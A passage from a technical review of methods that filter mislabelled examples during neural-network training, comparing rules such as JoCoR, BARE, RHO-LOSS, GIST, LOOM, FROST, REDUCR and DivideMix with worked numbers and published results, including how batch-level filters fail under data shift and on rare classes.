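Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating noisy labels by agreement*, also train two networks, but with one shared loss and on the same selected examples. Their method, JoCoR, adds a penalty for disagreement to the two ordinary losses. Apart from the exact weighting, an example's score is

$$\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \lambda \left[ D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) + D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1) \right]$$

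Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the cross-entropy losses of the two networks, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. JoCoR keeps the examples with the lowest scores. Training on this loss also makes the two networks' predictions more similar.

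*On the Effects of Different Types of Label Noise* (2022) explains the underlying assumption that the networks will agree on most correctly labelled examples and are unlikely to agree on mislabelled ones. In the invented batch, the two losses total 3.9 for the mislabelled cat and 3.3 for the hairless cat. The networks disagree strongly about the mislabelled cat, so with $\lambda = 1$ its score rises to 4.8, while the hairless cat's stays at about 3.3. JoCoR would drop the two mislabelled photographs and keep the other six.

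Agreement is weaker evidence when both networks have learned the same error. If annotators regularly label one breed of dog as "cat", two networks trained on their labels may agree on "cat".

### A threshold from the batch itself

Co-teaching needs an estimate of the noise rate, which is rarely available for real data. Patel and Sastry (2023), in *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, gave several filters, including Co-teaching, a noise rate of 50% when the true rate was 70%, and all of them lost accuracy.

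Their own rule, BARE, needs no noise rate. It groups the batch by given label and looks at the probability the network assigns to that label. For each label $c$, it computes the mean $\mu_c$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of these probabilities and keeps an example if

$$p_c(x) \geq \mu_c + \sigma_c$$

The four photographs labelled "cat" have a mean of 43% and a standard deviation of 37%, so the threshold is 80%. The threshold for "dog" is 76%. Only the clear cat and the clear dog pass. Both labels are correct, but the network has little left to learn from either photograph.

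In any set of numbers that are not all equal, at most half can lie one standard deviation or more above the mean. BARE's rule, as printed, should therefore never keep much more than half of a large batch, yet Patel and Sastry report that it kept about 80% of the examples in a CIFAR-10 experiment. The experiments probably used a looser threshold than the printed formula gives.

BARE added little to training time. Two hundred epochs on CIFAR-10 took 931 seconds with BARE, 826 with plain training and 1,688 with Co-teaching. On Clothing1M, BARE reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for plain training. DivideMix, a more elaborate method, reached 74.8% but needed about 2.4 times as much computation as BARE.

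The statistics for a label also become unreliable when a batch has few examples of it. If there is only one, its probability is the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so it always passes, even if the label is wrong. Patel and Sastry raise a similar concern about data sets with many classes, although their preliminary tests with 101 classes and batches of 128 went well. Their Clothing1M training set had equal numbers of images per class, so that experiment did not test the rule on rare classes.

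### Keeping high losses to save computation

Other researchers have instead favored examples with high losses, to make training faster. Examples with low losses produce small gradients, so a program can skip them and spend the computation on the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed selecting batches this way in 2015. In 2019, Angela Jiang and colleagues introduced selective backpropagation, which runs the forward pass on every example and the slower backward pass mainly on those with high losses. If the forward pass takes a third of the computation, skipping half of the backward passes saves a third of the total.

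The four photographs with the highest losses in the invented batch are the two mislabelled ones, plus the hairless cat and the dimly lit dog. Half of the selected labels are therefore wrong, compared with a quarter in the whole batch.

Mindermann and colleagues compared high-loss selection with random selection on CIFAR-10, keeping 10% of each large batch. With the original labels, high-loss selection reached 90% accuracy and random selection 87%. When they randomly changed 10% of the labels, high-loss selection fell to 28%, while random selection still reached 85%. Because the share of changed labels matched the share of examples kept, mislabeled examples alone could fill nearly every selected batch.

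### RHO-LOSS: subtracting what cannot be learned

RHO-LOSS, the method of Mindermann and colleagues, uses a second model to tell whether a high loss comes from a wrong label or from something the network has yet to learn. They train this model on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the same source. For an example with input $x$ and label $y$, the score is

$$\text{reducible loss} = L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_{ho}]$$

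The first term is the current network's loss after training on the data $D_t$. The second is the loss of the model trained on the held-out data $D_{ho}$. At each step, the method loads a large batch and trains on the 10% of examples with the highest scores.

If the network has already learned an example, both losses are low and so is the score. If the label is wrong, other data from the same source do not help to predict it, so both losses are high and largely cancel out. The score is high only if the loss is high for the current network but low for the held-out model.

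The formula comes from asking which example would most improve predictions on the held-out data. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too expensive. By Bayes' rule, however, the improvement that an example would bring to predictions of the held-out labels equals the improvement that the held-out data would bring to the prediction of that example's label:

$$\log \frac{p(y_{ho} \mid x_{ho}; D_t, (x,y))}{p(y_{ho} \mid x_{ho}; D_t)} = L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_t, D_{ho}]$$

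Strictly, the second model should therefore be trained on both $D_t$ and $D_{ho}$. RHO-LOSS leaves out $D_t$ so that the program can compute each example's second loss once, before training begins. This and other shortcuts change which examples the method selects. On a set of handwritten digits, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with those of a version that needs much more computation (1 would mean an identical order).

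The next table continues the invented batch. Its last column belongs to a gradient-based rule that comes later.

| Photograph | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss | Agreement with held-out gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary cat | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Hairless cat | 1.90 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Mislabelled dog | 3.91 | 3.69 | 0.22 | −0.80 |
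| Clear dog | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary dog | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Dimly lit dog | 1.20 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mislabelled cat | 0.92 | 3.00 | −2.08 | −0.50 |

If RHO-LOSS keeps half of this batch, it selects the hairless cat, the dimly lit dog, the ordinary dog and the ordinary cat. All four labels are correct, and the network still has something to learn from each. But the hairless cat ranks first only because the held-out data contained enough similar cats. Without them, the held-out model's loss might also be 1.90, which would make the reducible loss zero.

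Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues (2023), in *REDUCR*, found signs of this problem on Clothing1M. RHO-LOSS raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst class to 27.8%, compared with 39.2% for random selection and 40.4% for high-loss selection. The 27.8% figure had a standard deviation of 10 points across five runs. They attribute the drop to examples from a rare class having little effect on the total held-out loss. Their alternative, REDUCR, gives more weight to classes on which the network is doing badly. It reached 53.9% on the worst class and 72.7% on average.

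The table compares average accuracy on Clothing1M. The baseline is training on the same number of randomly selected examples, except for BARE, whose baseline is plain training on all examples.

| Rule | Study | Share kept | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | Mindermann and colleagues | 10% | 65% | 70% |
| High loss | Bankes and colleagues | 10% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| RHO-LOSS | Mindermann and colleagues | 10% | 72% | 70% |
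| RHO-LOSS | Bankes and colleagues | 10% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| BARE | Patel and Sastry | varies | 72.3% | 68.8% |

The two studies differ on how much high-loss selection hurts when the data contains real label errors, though they used networks of different sizes. In both, RHO-LOSS has a small advantage in final accuracy.

RHO-LOSS had a larger advantage in speed. Across several networks, it needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy on Clothing1M. It reduced computation by a much smaller factor, about 2.7 for the one network with a reported figure, because at each step it scores ten times as many examples as it trains on.

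### GIST: comparing gradients

*Pushing the Limits of Active Data Selection with Gradient Matching* (Zhang, 2025) ranks examples by gradient instead of loss. Its method, GIST, computes the gradient $g_i$ of each example in the batch and the gradient $g_{ho}$ of the average loss on a small, fixed held-out set. It keeps the examples whose gradients best match $g_{ho}$.

The reason is a standard approximation. If the program takes a small step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ alone, the held-out loss changes to

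$$L_{ho}(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_{ho}(\theta) - \eta \, g_i \cdot g_{ho}$$

The dot product $g_i \cdot g_{ho}$ is positive when the example's gradient and the held-out gradient point in broadly similar directions, and a training step on that example then lowers the held-out loss. An image of a dog labelled "cat" usually has a negative dot product, because it pushes the network away from what it learns from correctly labelled dog images.

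In the invented batch, ranking by the dot product would keep the dimly lit dog, the two ordinary photographs and the clear dog, and drop both wrong labels. It would also drop the hairless cat, because a small held-out set may contain no similar animals.

Zhang tested GIST on Clothing1M and ImageNet, where it outperformed the other selection methods at a range of selection ratios. It also tended to balance the classes, though it wasn't programmed to. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since it needs a separate gradient for every candidate, including those it discards. Zhang reduced the computation by using only some of the network's layers or by compressing the gradients.

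### Is filtering better than using the whole batch?

A filter can beat random selection and still be worse than no filter, because training on the whole batch uses more data per step. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering, random selection and whole-batch training for fine-tuning language models. Each filter kept 64 of the 128 examples in a batch. With clean data, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.7% on four tasks with the RHO-LOSS filter, 52.6% with a random half of each batch and 54.2% with the whole batch.

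They then replaced 20% or 40% of the training answers with answers to other questions. The table shows average accuracy at each noise rate and, for 20% noise, the share of wrong answers among the selected examples.

| Rule | Wrong answers selected | No noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 20.0% | 54.2% | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| Random half | 20.0% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
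| High loss | 43.6% | 52.8% | 47.2% | 41.9% |
| GradMatch | 27.5% | 53.7% | 50.2% | 46.3% |
| GREATS | 9.8% | 54.6% | 52.7% | 50.1% |
| LOOM | 3.6% | 56.5% | 55.4% | 53.3% |

High-loss selection again favoured examples with wrong labels. GREATS, which works much like GIST, used the gradient of only five clean validation examples per task. At 40% noise, it beat training on the whole batch by almost three points.

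GradMatch and LOOM, Chen and colleagues' own method, need no held-out data. GradMatch looks for a subset whose combined gradient matches that of the whole batch. Each example is itself part of that target, so an example with a very large gradient appears to match well, and wrong labels often have large gradients. LOOM compares each example only with the others:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

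Here $B$ is the batch size. An example with a wrong answer usually has a gradient that the other examples do not share, which makes $c_j$ small. LOOM uses the $c_j$ values to choose and weight a subset. Putting each example back into its own target, with no other change, lowered accuracy on clean data from 56.5% to 53.7%.

Comparing examples with the rest of their batch puts rare data at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues inspected the 500 examples that LOOM weighted lowest in one run and found that 19% were correct and well formed. When they pooled the four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest, a set of mathematics problems that made up 5% of the data. Comparing each example only with others from the same set fixed this, but it requires knowing which set each example came from.

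## Why filters inside a batch fail when the data shift

A filter that drops a fixed share of every batch works best when all batches contain the same mixture of examples. Random sampling makes the mixture vary slightly between batches even if the source never changes, and a change in the source can make it vary much more.

### How many wrong labels a batch contains

Suppose a data set of $N$ examples has a noise rate of $r$, and a program draws a batch of $B$ examples at random. The number of wrong labels in the batch, $k$, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

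$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{rN}{k}\binom{(1-r)N}{B-k}}{\binom{N}{B}}$$

Its mean is $rB$, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{B\,r(1-r)\,\frac{N-B}{N-1}}$$

If 25% of the labels in a large data set are wrong, a random batch of 32 examples contains eight wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Only about one batch in six contains exactly eight.

Suppose a filter drops eight examples from every batch and always ranks wrong labels above correct ones for removal. It still drops three correct examples from a batch with five wrong labels, and keeps three wrong labels in a batch with eleven. On average, it loses about one correct example per batch and keeps about one wrong one, so 4% of the selected labels are wrong despite the perfect ranking. If the filter drops the same fraction of larger batches, this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size,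 falling to 2% for batches of 128 and 0.7% for batches of 1,000.

In *Exploiting Web Images for Fine-Grained Visual Recognition by Eliminating Noisy Samples*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the hypergeometric argument against batch-level filtering. They trained a network on web images of 200 kinds of bird, using a filter that ranked the whole training set and dropped the worst 25%. The dropped images made up 12% to 42% of each batch within one epoch, and 6% to 48% over more than 25,000 batches.

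These figures are estimates of the noise rate, because they count every dropped image as noisy. They are also about what chance alone would produce. In batches of 64, the size used in the first stage of training, chance gives a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, and any other quarter of the images would be spread just as unevenly across batches. The figures are therefore not evidence that the filter dropped the right images.

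Liu and colleagues directly compared selecting images from the whole data set in one run with selecting them within each batch in another.

| Selection | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole data set | 76.53% | 77.22% |
| Within each batch | 83.21% | 75.66% |

Batch-level filtering gave higher accuracy on the training labels but lower accuracy on the test set, which suggests that the network had fitted more of the wrong labels. The 1.6-point loss is small compared with the benefit of filtering, since the same network reached only 66.57% without a filter. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain because there is only one figure for each setting.

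Uneven batches can explain only a small part of why Co-teaching drops different images from one epoch to the next, although Liu and colleagues blame them for this too. Of the images that Co-teaching dropped in an epoch, only about 10% had also been dropped in the two epochs before. Dropping a quarter of the images at random would give 6%, while a filter with a perfect ranking would give more than half, even in batches as small as 16. Most of the instability therefore probably came from the ranking, which must have changed a great deal between epochs.

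### When the noise rate changes

Larger batches reduce the errors that chance causes. They don't help if the noise rate itself changes from one batch to the next.

Suppose a stream alternates between two sources, one with 5% wrong labels and the other with 45%. Each batch holds 1,000 examples from one source. The filter again ranks examples perfectly and drops 25% of each batch, which is the stream's overall noise rate.

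| | Cleaner source | Noisier source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the batch | 50 | 450 |
| Examples dropped | 250 | 250 |
| Correct examples lost | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong labels kept | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong share of the selection | 0% | 27% |

The filter discards 200 correctly labelled examples from the cleaner source, then keeps 200 mislabelled ones from the noisier source for training. A single cut-off across both batches would have removed all 500 mislabelled examples and no correct ones.

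Chance causes few of the filter's errors. The number of wrong labels varies by chance by about 7 in a batch from the cleaner source and 16 in a batch from the noisier one. With batches of 10,000 examples, the filter would make 2,000 errors in each, which is still 20% of the batch. A larger batch helps only if it includes both sources. On a stream, that means holding back the data until the source changes.

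A rule that computes a threshold from each batch, as BARE does, can keep more examples from a clean batch than from a noisy one. It is less vulnerable to data shift than a fixed drop rate, as long as correct and wrong labels still get different scores.

The example is a calculation, not an experiment. Researchers usually fix one noise rate for a whole run, so we can still only infer how much accuracy a trained network would lose this way.

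### Why a new class looks like noise

Even a threshold that adapts to the batch can fail when a new class appears. Suppose a network has learned nine classes and gives a new, tenth class a probability of 1%. A correctly labelled photograph of the tenth class then has a loss of 4.6. A mislabelled photograph of a familiar class has the same loss if the network gives its label a probability of 1%, so a filter that uses only the loss cannot tell the two apart.

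A batch of 100 examples might contain 75 correctly labelled photographs of familiar classes, 15 mislabelled photographs and 10 correctly labelled photographs of a new class. If the last two groups have the highest losses, a filter that drops the 25 examples with the highest losses removes the entire new class along with the mislabelled photographs.

The exclusion then reinforces itself. Only examples with the new label raise that class's logit, and the filter has dropped them all. The 75 remaining examples each lower it slightly, so the loss on the new class stays high or rises while the loss on familiar classes keeps falling. In the next batch, the new class stands out even more, so the network never trains on the photographs, even though they may be easy to learn.

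The outcome depends on how many examples the filter drops. If the same batch had 20 wrong labels instead of 15, 30 examples would have high losses but the filter would drop only 25. If those losses were similar, one or two photographs of the new class would get through on average. Unlike random errors, these photographs would all push the network in the same direction, so it might start to learn the class. Overestimating the noise rate is therefore particularly risky when new classes arrive.

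The risk of filtering out a new class is greatest when a few of its examples arrive among many familiar ones. If every example in a batch belongs to a new class, a filter that always drops 25% still keeps the other 75%, although its ranking means little at first. The usual benchmarks abruptly replace one set of classes with another, so they could understate the problem.

Classes present from the start of training have an advantage over those that arrive later. With ten classes, every example starts with a loss of about 2.3, and Co-teaching drops few examples in the early epochs. When a new class arrives later, the filter compares its examples' losses with those of classes the network has already learned, and by then the filter is dropping its full share of examples.

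A filter that drops high-loss examples can also discard a tail class when the data haven't shifted, because the network learns that class late and its loss stays high until then. Researchers have tested this directly.

### Rare classes in medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods for learning from noisy labels on seven medical image datasets. One, DermaMNIST, has 7,008 training images of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. The researchers gave 20% of the images wrong labels, with errors that depended on the individual image, and tracked which images Co-teaching selected.

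Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. In two of the smaller classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training and ended with an accuracy of zero. The correctly labelled images in these two classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the data set. Over the last five epochs, Co-teaching averaged 73.1% accuracy, while plain training on every image, including the mislabelled ones, averaged 80.0%.

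With 50% noise the order reversed, and Co-teaching reached 65.7% against 55.4% for plain training, but it still did worse than plain training on most classes other than the largest. A filter can therefore raise overall accuracy while making the network worse at recognising rare diseases.

DermaMNIST differs from other data sets in many ways, so its results don't isolate the effect of class imbalance. To isolate it, Ma and colleagues used PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue images of roughly equal size. With 20% noise, Co-teaching beat plain training on every class. They then cut the class sizes to an imbalance ratio of 100 and repeated the test. Co-teaching still did better overall, with 87.6% against 82.5%, but it did worse than plain training on the rare classes. This is good evidence that imbalance causes the damage, although the cut also reduced the total number of images.

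They also tested three data sets with real label errors. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain photographs of retinas, graded by the severity of diabetic eye disease, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays. The table shows average accuracy over the last five epochs. The DISC method tracks the network's confidence in each example during training and corrects some of the labels.

| Data set | Plain training | Co-teaching | DISC | DISC with MedSSL |
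|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 46.4% | 38.3% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| Kaggle DR+ | 65.6% | 62.4% | 54.0% | 68.5% |
| CheXpert | 37.1% | 35.3% | 31.4% | 40.7% |

Co-teaching did worse than plain training on all three datasets. On DRTiD, it roughly matched plain training on the first three of the five grades and failed completely on the last two. On Kaggle DR+, it recognised only healthy eyes.

DISC too discarded all the correctly labelled images of one rare class on DermaMNIST, even though it uses information from beyond the current batch. A longer record of each example is therefore not enough to protect rare classes if the filter applies the same standard to every class.

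Ma and colleagues' modification, MedSSL, sets a separate confidence threshold for each class according to its size. It raised DISC's performance above that of plain training on all three data sets. MedSSL also changes the labels used early in training and adds a term to the loss, so the improvement may not come from the thresholds alone.

These experiments show that a filter can shut out a rare class. Every class was present from the first epoch in all of them, so the claim that a filter will also shut out a new class in a stream is an inference from the same mechanism.

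### Remedies tested on data that do not change

Chen and colleagues' method, LOOM, filtered out most wrong answers by comparing each example with the rest of its batch. It works better with larger batches because averaging more gradients gives a more reliable reference. Its advantage over training on the whole batch grew from 1.1 points with 16 candidates to 2.4 points with 256.

LOOM's theory assumes that all the candidates are independent draws from one distribution. A mixed batch shows why this matters. Suppose a share $s$ of the examples comes from a small source and the rest from a large one. The average gradients of the two sources have the same length $\|\mu\|$ and are orthogonal, so that neither source helps with the other. In a large batch, the average agreement scores are then

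$$c_{\text{small}} \approx s\,\|\mu\|^2 \qquad c_{\text{large}} \approx (1-s)\,\|\mu\|^2$$

In the pooled data of Chen and colleagues, mathematics problems made up 5.3% of the examples, so $s = 0.053$ and a mathematics problem scores about 18 times lower than an example from the large source. A wrong answer that agrees with nothing scores about zero, so a correct mathematics problem's score is much closer to an error's than to a typical example's. A larger batch makes the scores more precise but leaves their ratio unchanged. The low score is consistent with the low weight that LOOM gave these problems.

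The wrong answers that LOOM filtered out were also random, so they had little in common. If many annotators make the same mistake, the gradients from their examples reinforce each other, and the mistake would probably be harder for LOOM to detect.

A different approach is to compare the batch with earlier ones. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, do this for synthetic data, which a program generates to supplement real examples. Their method, FROST, trains on a real batch and a synthetic batch at each step and filters only the synthetic one:

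1. Keep a running average of the gradients from real batches.
2. Score each synthetic example by the dot product of its gradient with that average.
3. Average the scores over the synthetic batch to get $U_t$, and compare it with the mean $\hat{\mu}_t$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}_t$ of recent batches:

$$z_t = \frac{U_t - \hat{\mu}_t}{\hat{\sigma}_t}$$

4. Keep the whole batch if $z_t$ lies within a set band. Otherwise, drop the examples with low scores and those with unusually high ones.

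The upper limit excludes batches with very high scores. In a short test on images, these batches made accuracy less stable, even though a high score should mean a useful batch. After 30 steps, accuracy was 57.2% with these batches, compared with 59.9% with batches within the band.

The researchers also tried discarding every batch outside the band, which ran from −0.025 to 1. On a task that turns questions into database queries, this threw away 80% of the synthetic data and gave worse results than the full method. If batch scores follow a bell curve, as Wu and colleagues assume, about 65% of batches fall outside the band by chance, even when the quality of the data never changes.

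FROST instead removed roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of the examples in such batches, and dropped 20.4% of the synthetic data overall. The resulting model answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.8% after training on all the synthetic data and 64.1% after dropping the same share at random.

A second test used an advertising system that predicts purchases, app installs and sign-ups. Its synthetic examples were real purchases and sign-ups that a program had matched to advertisements by guesswork, so many matches were probably wrong. The table shows how much prediction error changed relative to training on real data alone, and lower is better. Error is the average cross-entropy divided by the cross-entropy of always predicting the average rate.

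| Treatment of the synthetic data | Share dropped | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0% | +0.211% |
| Drop at random | 30% | +0.118% |
| Drop at random | 70% | +0.023% |
| Reject whole batches | 70% | +0.074% |
| Filter every batch | 54% | +0.036% |
| FROST | 36% | −0.096% |

Rejecting whole batches was worse than dropping the same share of the data at random. Only FROST made the synthetic data useful. The improvement is small, but Wu and colleagues cite earlier industrial studies that treat 0.02% as significant.

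The advertising model was trained on 14 days of data and tested on a later day, which is at most a mild shift. FROST's behavior under a larger shift can only be inferred from its formula. If the quality of the synthetic data declined slowly, the record of recent batches would decline with it, $z_t$ would stay near zero, and FROST would keep batches that it would have filtered earlier. A sudden decline would push batches out of the band until the record adjusted. FROST also treats all the real data as reliable, so it offers no protection when the only available stream is noisy.

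### Remedies tested when training and test data differ

Some filters have been tested in a harder setting, where the training data differ from the test data. In these experiments, the make-up of the training data stays the same throughout.

In Clothing1M, the class on which networks do worst is much more common in the test set than in the training set, so neglecting it during filtering lowers overall accuracy. REDUCR (Bankes et al.) gives each class a priority weight that carries over from one batch to the next. It was almost twice as accurate as RHO-LOSS on the worst class.

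Before training, REDUCR uses held-out data to train one reference model for each class, with extra emphasis on that class. During training, it scores an example by how far the network's loss exceeds each reference model's loss, counting negative differences as zero, and adds up the results using the class weights. After each step it updates the weight $w_c$ of every class:

$$w_{t+1,c} = \frac{w_{t,c}\, e^{-\eta \alpha_c}}{\sum_j w_{t,j}\, e^{-\eta \alpha_j}}$$

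The quantity $\alpha_c$ falls when the network's loss on held-out examples of class $c$ rises, so a neglected class gains weight. Suppose two classes start with equal weights and their held-out losses stay at 2.5 and 0.5. With the paper's setting of $\eta = 0.0001$, and ignoring the other part of $\alpha_c$, the ratio of the weights grows by 0.02% per step. After 10,000 steps, the neglected class has 88% of the weight. One unusual batch therefore changes the weights little, but updates this slow could be a drawback on a stream that shifts quickly.

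In another experiment, Bankes and colleagues made one class of CIFAR-10 ten times rarer than in a balanced set. REDUCR's median accuracy on the worst class was 14 points higher than RHO-LOSS's. These results are the best evidence that memory across batches protects rare classes, but the method needs held-out examples of each class in advance, so it has no reference model for an unexpected class.

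The computation also grows with the number of classes, so for CIFAR-100 the researchers combined the 100 classes into 20 groups of related classes. After 10,000 steps, accuracy on the worst class was 26.0% with REDUCR, 17.6% with high-loss selection and 16.0% with RHO-LOSS. High-loss selection reached a similar level to REDUCR after another 10,000 steps, so REDUCR's advantage on this data set was mainly speed.

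Other researchers trained a second network, a selector, to weight examples by how useful they are. Training adjusts the selector so that a step on the weighted batch lowers the loss on a validation set. Du, Zhao and Li (2026) studied such selectors in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, using four image collections whose training images differ from their test images. In one, a network may train on photographs and be tested on sketches. About half of the training images were synthetic, while the validation images resembled the test images.

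These selectors often disappoint, and Du and colleagues trace part of the problem to competition between examples. In a simplified version with a separate weight $w_i$ for each example, the update is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{\eta_\theta \eta_w}{S}\,(a_i - \bar{a})$$

Here $a_i$ is the dot product of the example's gradient with the validation gradient, $\bar{a}$ is the weighted average of $a_i$ over the batch, $S$ is the sum of the weights, and $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_w$ are learning rates. An example gains weight only if it agrees with the validation data more than the average does. As these examples gain weight, they raise the average, so more of the others fall below it. The researchers proved that if the $a_i$ stay constant and one is larger than the rest, that example ends up with all the weight.

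The weighting was less extreme in real training, but single examples still took between a twentieth and a quarter of the total weight. If one example in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the batch carries about as much information as 14 equally weighted examples. The selector's gradient then depends heavily on which example has the most weight. It had roughly ten times as much noise relative to its signal as the classifier's gradient.

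Larger batches reduced this problem. Average test accuracy was 68.3% without selection, 71.0% with a selector trained on batches of 64, 72.7% with batches of 256 and 73.8% with batches of 1,024. With batches of 64, the selector did worse than no selection when the test images were sketches.

Large batches alone were not enough, however. The successful selector also used information about each image, such as its distance from other training and validation images and how often a network had forgotten it. When the selector received only the raw image, batches of 1,024 gave 68.2%, no better than training without selection.

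In the same experiments, a filter's effect depended on which data defined a good example. One of the simpler filters keeps an image if a separate classifier is confident about its label. This filter lowered average accuracy by 5.4 points when the classifier had learned from the training images, but raised it by 2.6 points when the classifier had learned from the validation images. A filter based on the old distribution can remove the examples that would prepare the network for the new one.

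Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained on mostly English data and tested on questions in several languages. GREATS, which had one validation example per language, beat LOOM by 1.5 to 1.8 points, although LOOM was ahead on two other tests.

A few examples from the new distribution can help, but more are better. When Du and colleagues reduced their validation sets to five images per class on three of the collections, the selector's average accuracy fell from 65.4% to 61.5%, still above the 57.8% reached without selection. If a stream shifts without warning, even five labelled images per class are unavailable until someone notices the change and collects them.

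## Judging examples by the whole data set or by their history

A filter can compare an example with the whole data set or with the example's own history, rather than only with the others in its batch. The methods below keep scores to do this, but no separate store of examples. Researchers designed them for fixed data sets that a network trains on many times.

### One cut-off for all losses

DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi introduced in 2020, is a standard example of global selection. Before each epoch, it computes the loss of every training example and fits two bell curves (Gaussians) to the results, one for low losses and one for high losses. The probability that example $i$ belongs to the low-loss curve is

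$$w_i = \frac{\pi_1 N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1 N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + \pi_2 N(\ell_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve $N$, and $\pi$ is that curve's share of the examples. DivideMix treats $w_i$ as the probability that the label is correct.

Suppose 75% of the losses form a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the rest form one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. An example with a loss of 0.9 then has a 92% chance of belonging to the low-loss curve, and one with a loss of 1.2 has a 36% chance. The two curves are equally likely at a loss of about 1.15. This method doesn't need to be given the noise rate. Because it applies the same cut-off to every batch, it removes more examples from a noisy batch than from a clean one.

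DivideMix removes the labels from the examples that fail but keeps their images for semi-supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled and unlabelled data together. Two networks predict the missing labels, and each trains on the other's division of the data, for the same reason as in Co-teaching.

This combination makes it hard to tell how much global selection contributes. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects results for both methods. On the 50-class version of WebVision, DivideMix reached 77.3% and Co-teaching 63.6%. But on three sets of web photographs of aircraft, birds and cars, both averaged 80.4%, and DivideMix was two points behind on the birds.

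A single cut-off also puts rare classes at a disadvantage. DivideMix may remove the correct label of an image from a rare class, and the networks are then likely to guess a more common class.

### A threshold carried from epoch to epoch

DivideMix passes every example through the network at least twice per epoch, once to judge it and once to train on it. Sun and colleagues' own method, Jo-SNC, avoids the extra pass. It filters each batch as it comes, but against thresholds from earlier epochs. An example's score is

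$$s_i = 1 - D_{JS}(p_i \,\|\, y_i)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ measures how far the predicted probabilities $p_i$ are from the label $y_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented batch of cats and dogs, the clear cat would score 0.97, the hairless cat 0.32 and the mislabelled dog 0.07.

If the label puts all its weight on one class, this score depends only on the predicted probability of that class, so it ranks examples exactly as the loss does. Its advantage is the fixed scale. A few enormous losses can distort an average loss, but they can't do much to an average score, and Jo-SNC builds its thresholds from averages. For class $c$ in epoch $t$, the threshold is

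$$\tau_t(c) = \omega\,\tau_{t-1}(c) + (1-\omega)\,\bar{s}_t(c)$$

where $\bar{s}_t(c)$ is the average score of the examples labelled $c$ in that epoch. Training needs a forward pass anyway, so the scores add little computation.

The parameter $\omega$ sets how slowly the thresholds move. In most of the CIFAR experiments it was 0.975 after the first ten epochs, so an old threshold loses half its influence in about 27 epochs. Sun and colleagues used 0.995 for 20% symmetric noise and 0.925 for 80%. The best value of $\omega$ therefore depends on the noise rate, even though Jo-SNC doesn't take that rate as an input.

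An example can also pass because of its neighbours, the ten images with the most similar features. All ten must have the same label as the example, and their average score must exceed the threshold. The hairless cat could pass this way if its neighbours were cats that the network recognises. The mislabelled dog would probably fail, because most of its neighbours would be dogs labelled "dog".

Jo-SNC then sorts the rejected examples by comparing the network's predictions on two altered versions of each image. If the predictions differ strongly, it treats the image as open-set noise and only trains the network to rule out an unlikely class. Otherwise, it uses a slowly changing average of the network's weights to pick several likely labels.

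The researchers tested these parts on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 classes were missing from the label set but their images remained in the training data. The table shows test accuracy with 50% symmetric or 40% class-to-class noise among the other 80 classes.

| Version | Symmetric | Class-to-class |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Example's own score only | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Neighbours only | 60.4% | 62.3% |
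| One average threshold for all classes | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| One threshold from two Gaussians | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Preset thresholds | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Discard mislabelled images of known classes | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Discard open-set images | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Separate thresholds for each class helped most with class-to-class noise, adding three points over a single average. Evidence from neighbouring examples added less than one point there.

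Much of Jo-SNC's accuracy comes from three loss terms that do not select examples. They reward consistency, for example between predictions for two versions of the same image. With symmetric noise, training only on the selected examples gave 56.1% accuracy, using the rejected ones as well gave 56.8%, and adding the three loss terms raised it to 62.9%. The paper's results for the full method in this setting range from 61.8% to 62.9%, partly because some are averages over the last epochs and others come from the best epoch, so differences of less than a point mean little.

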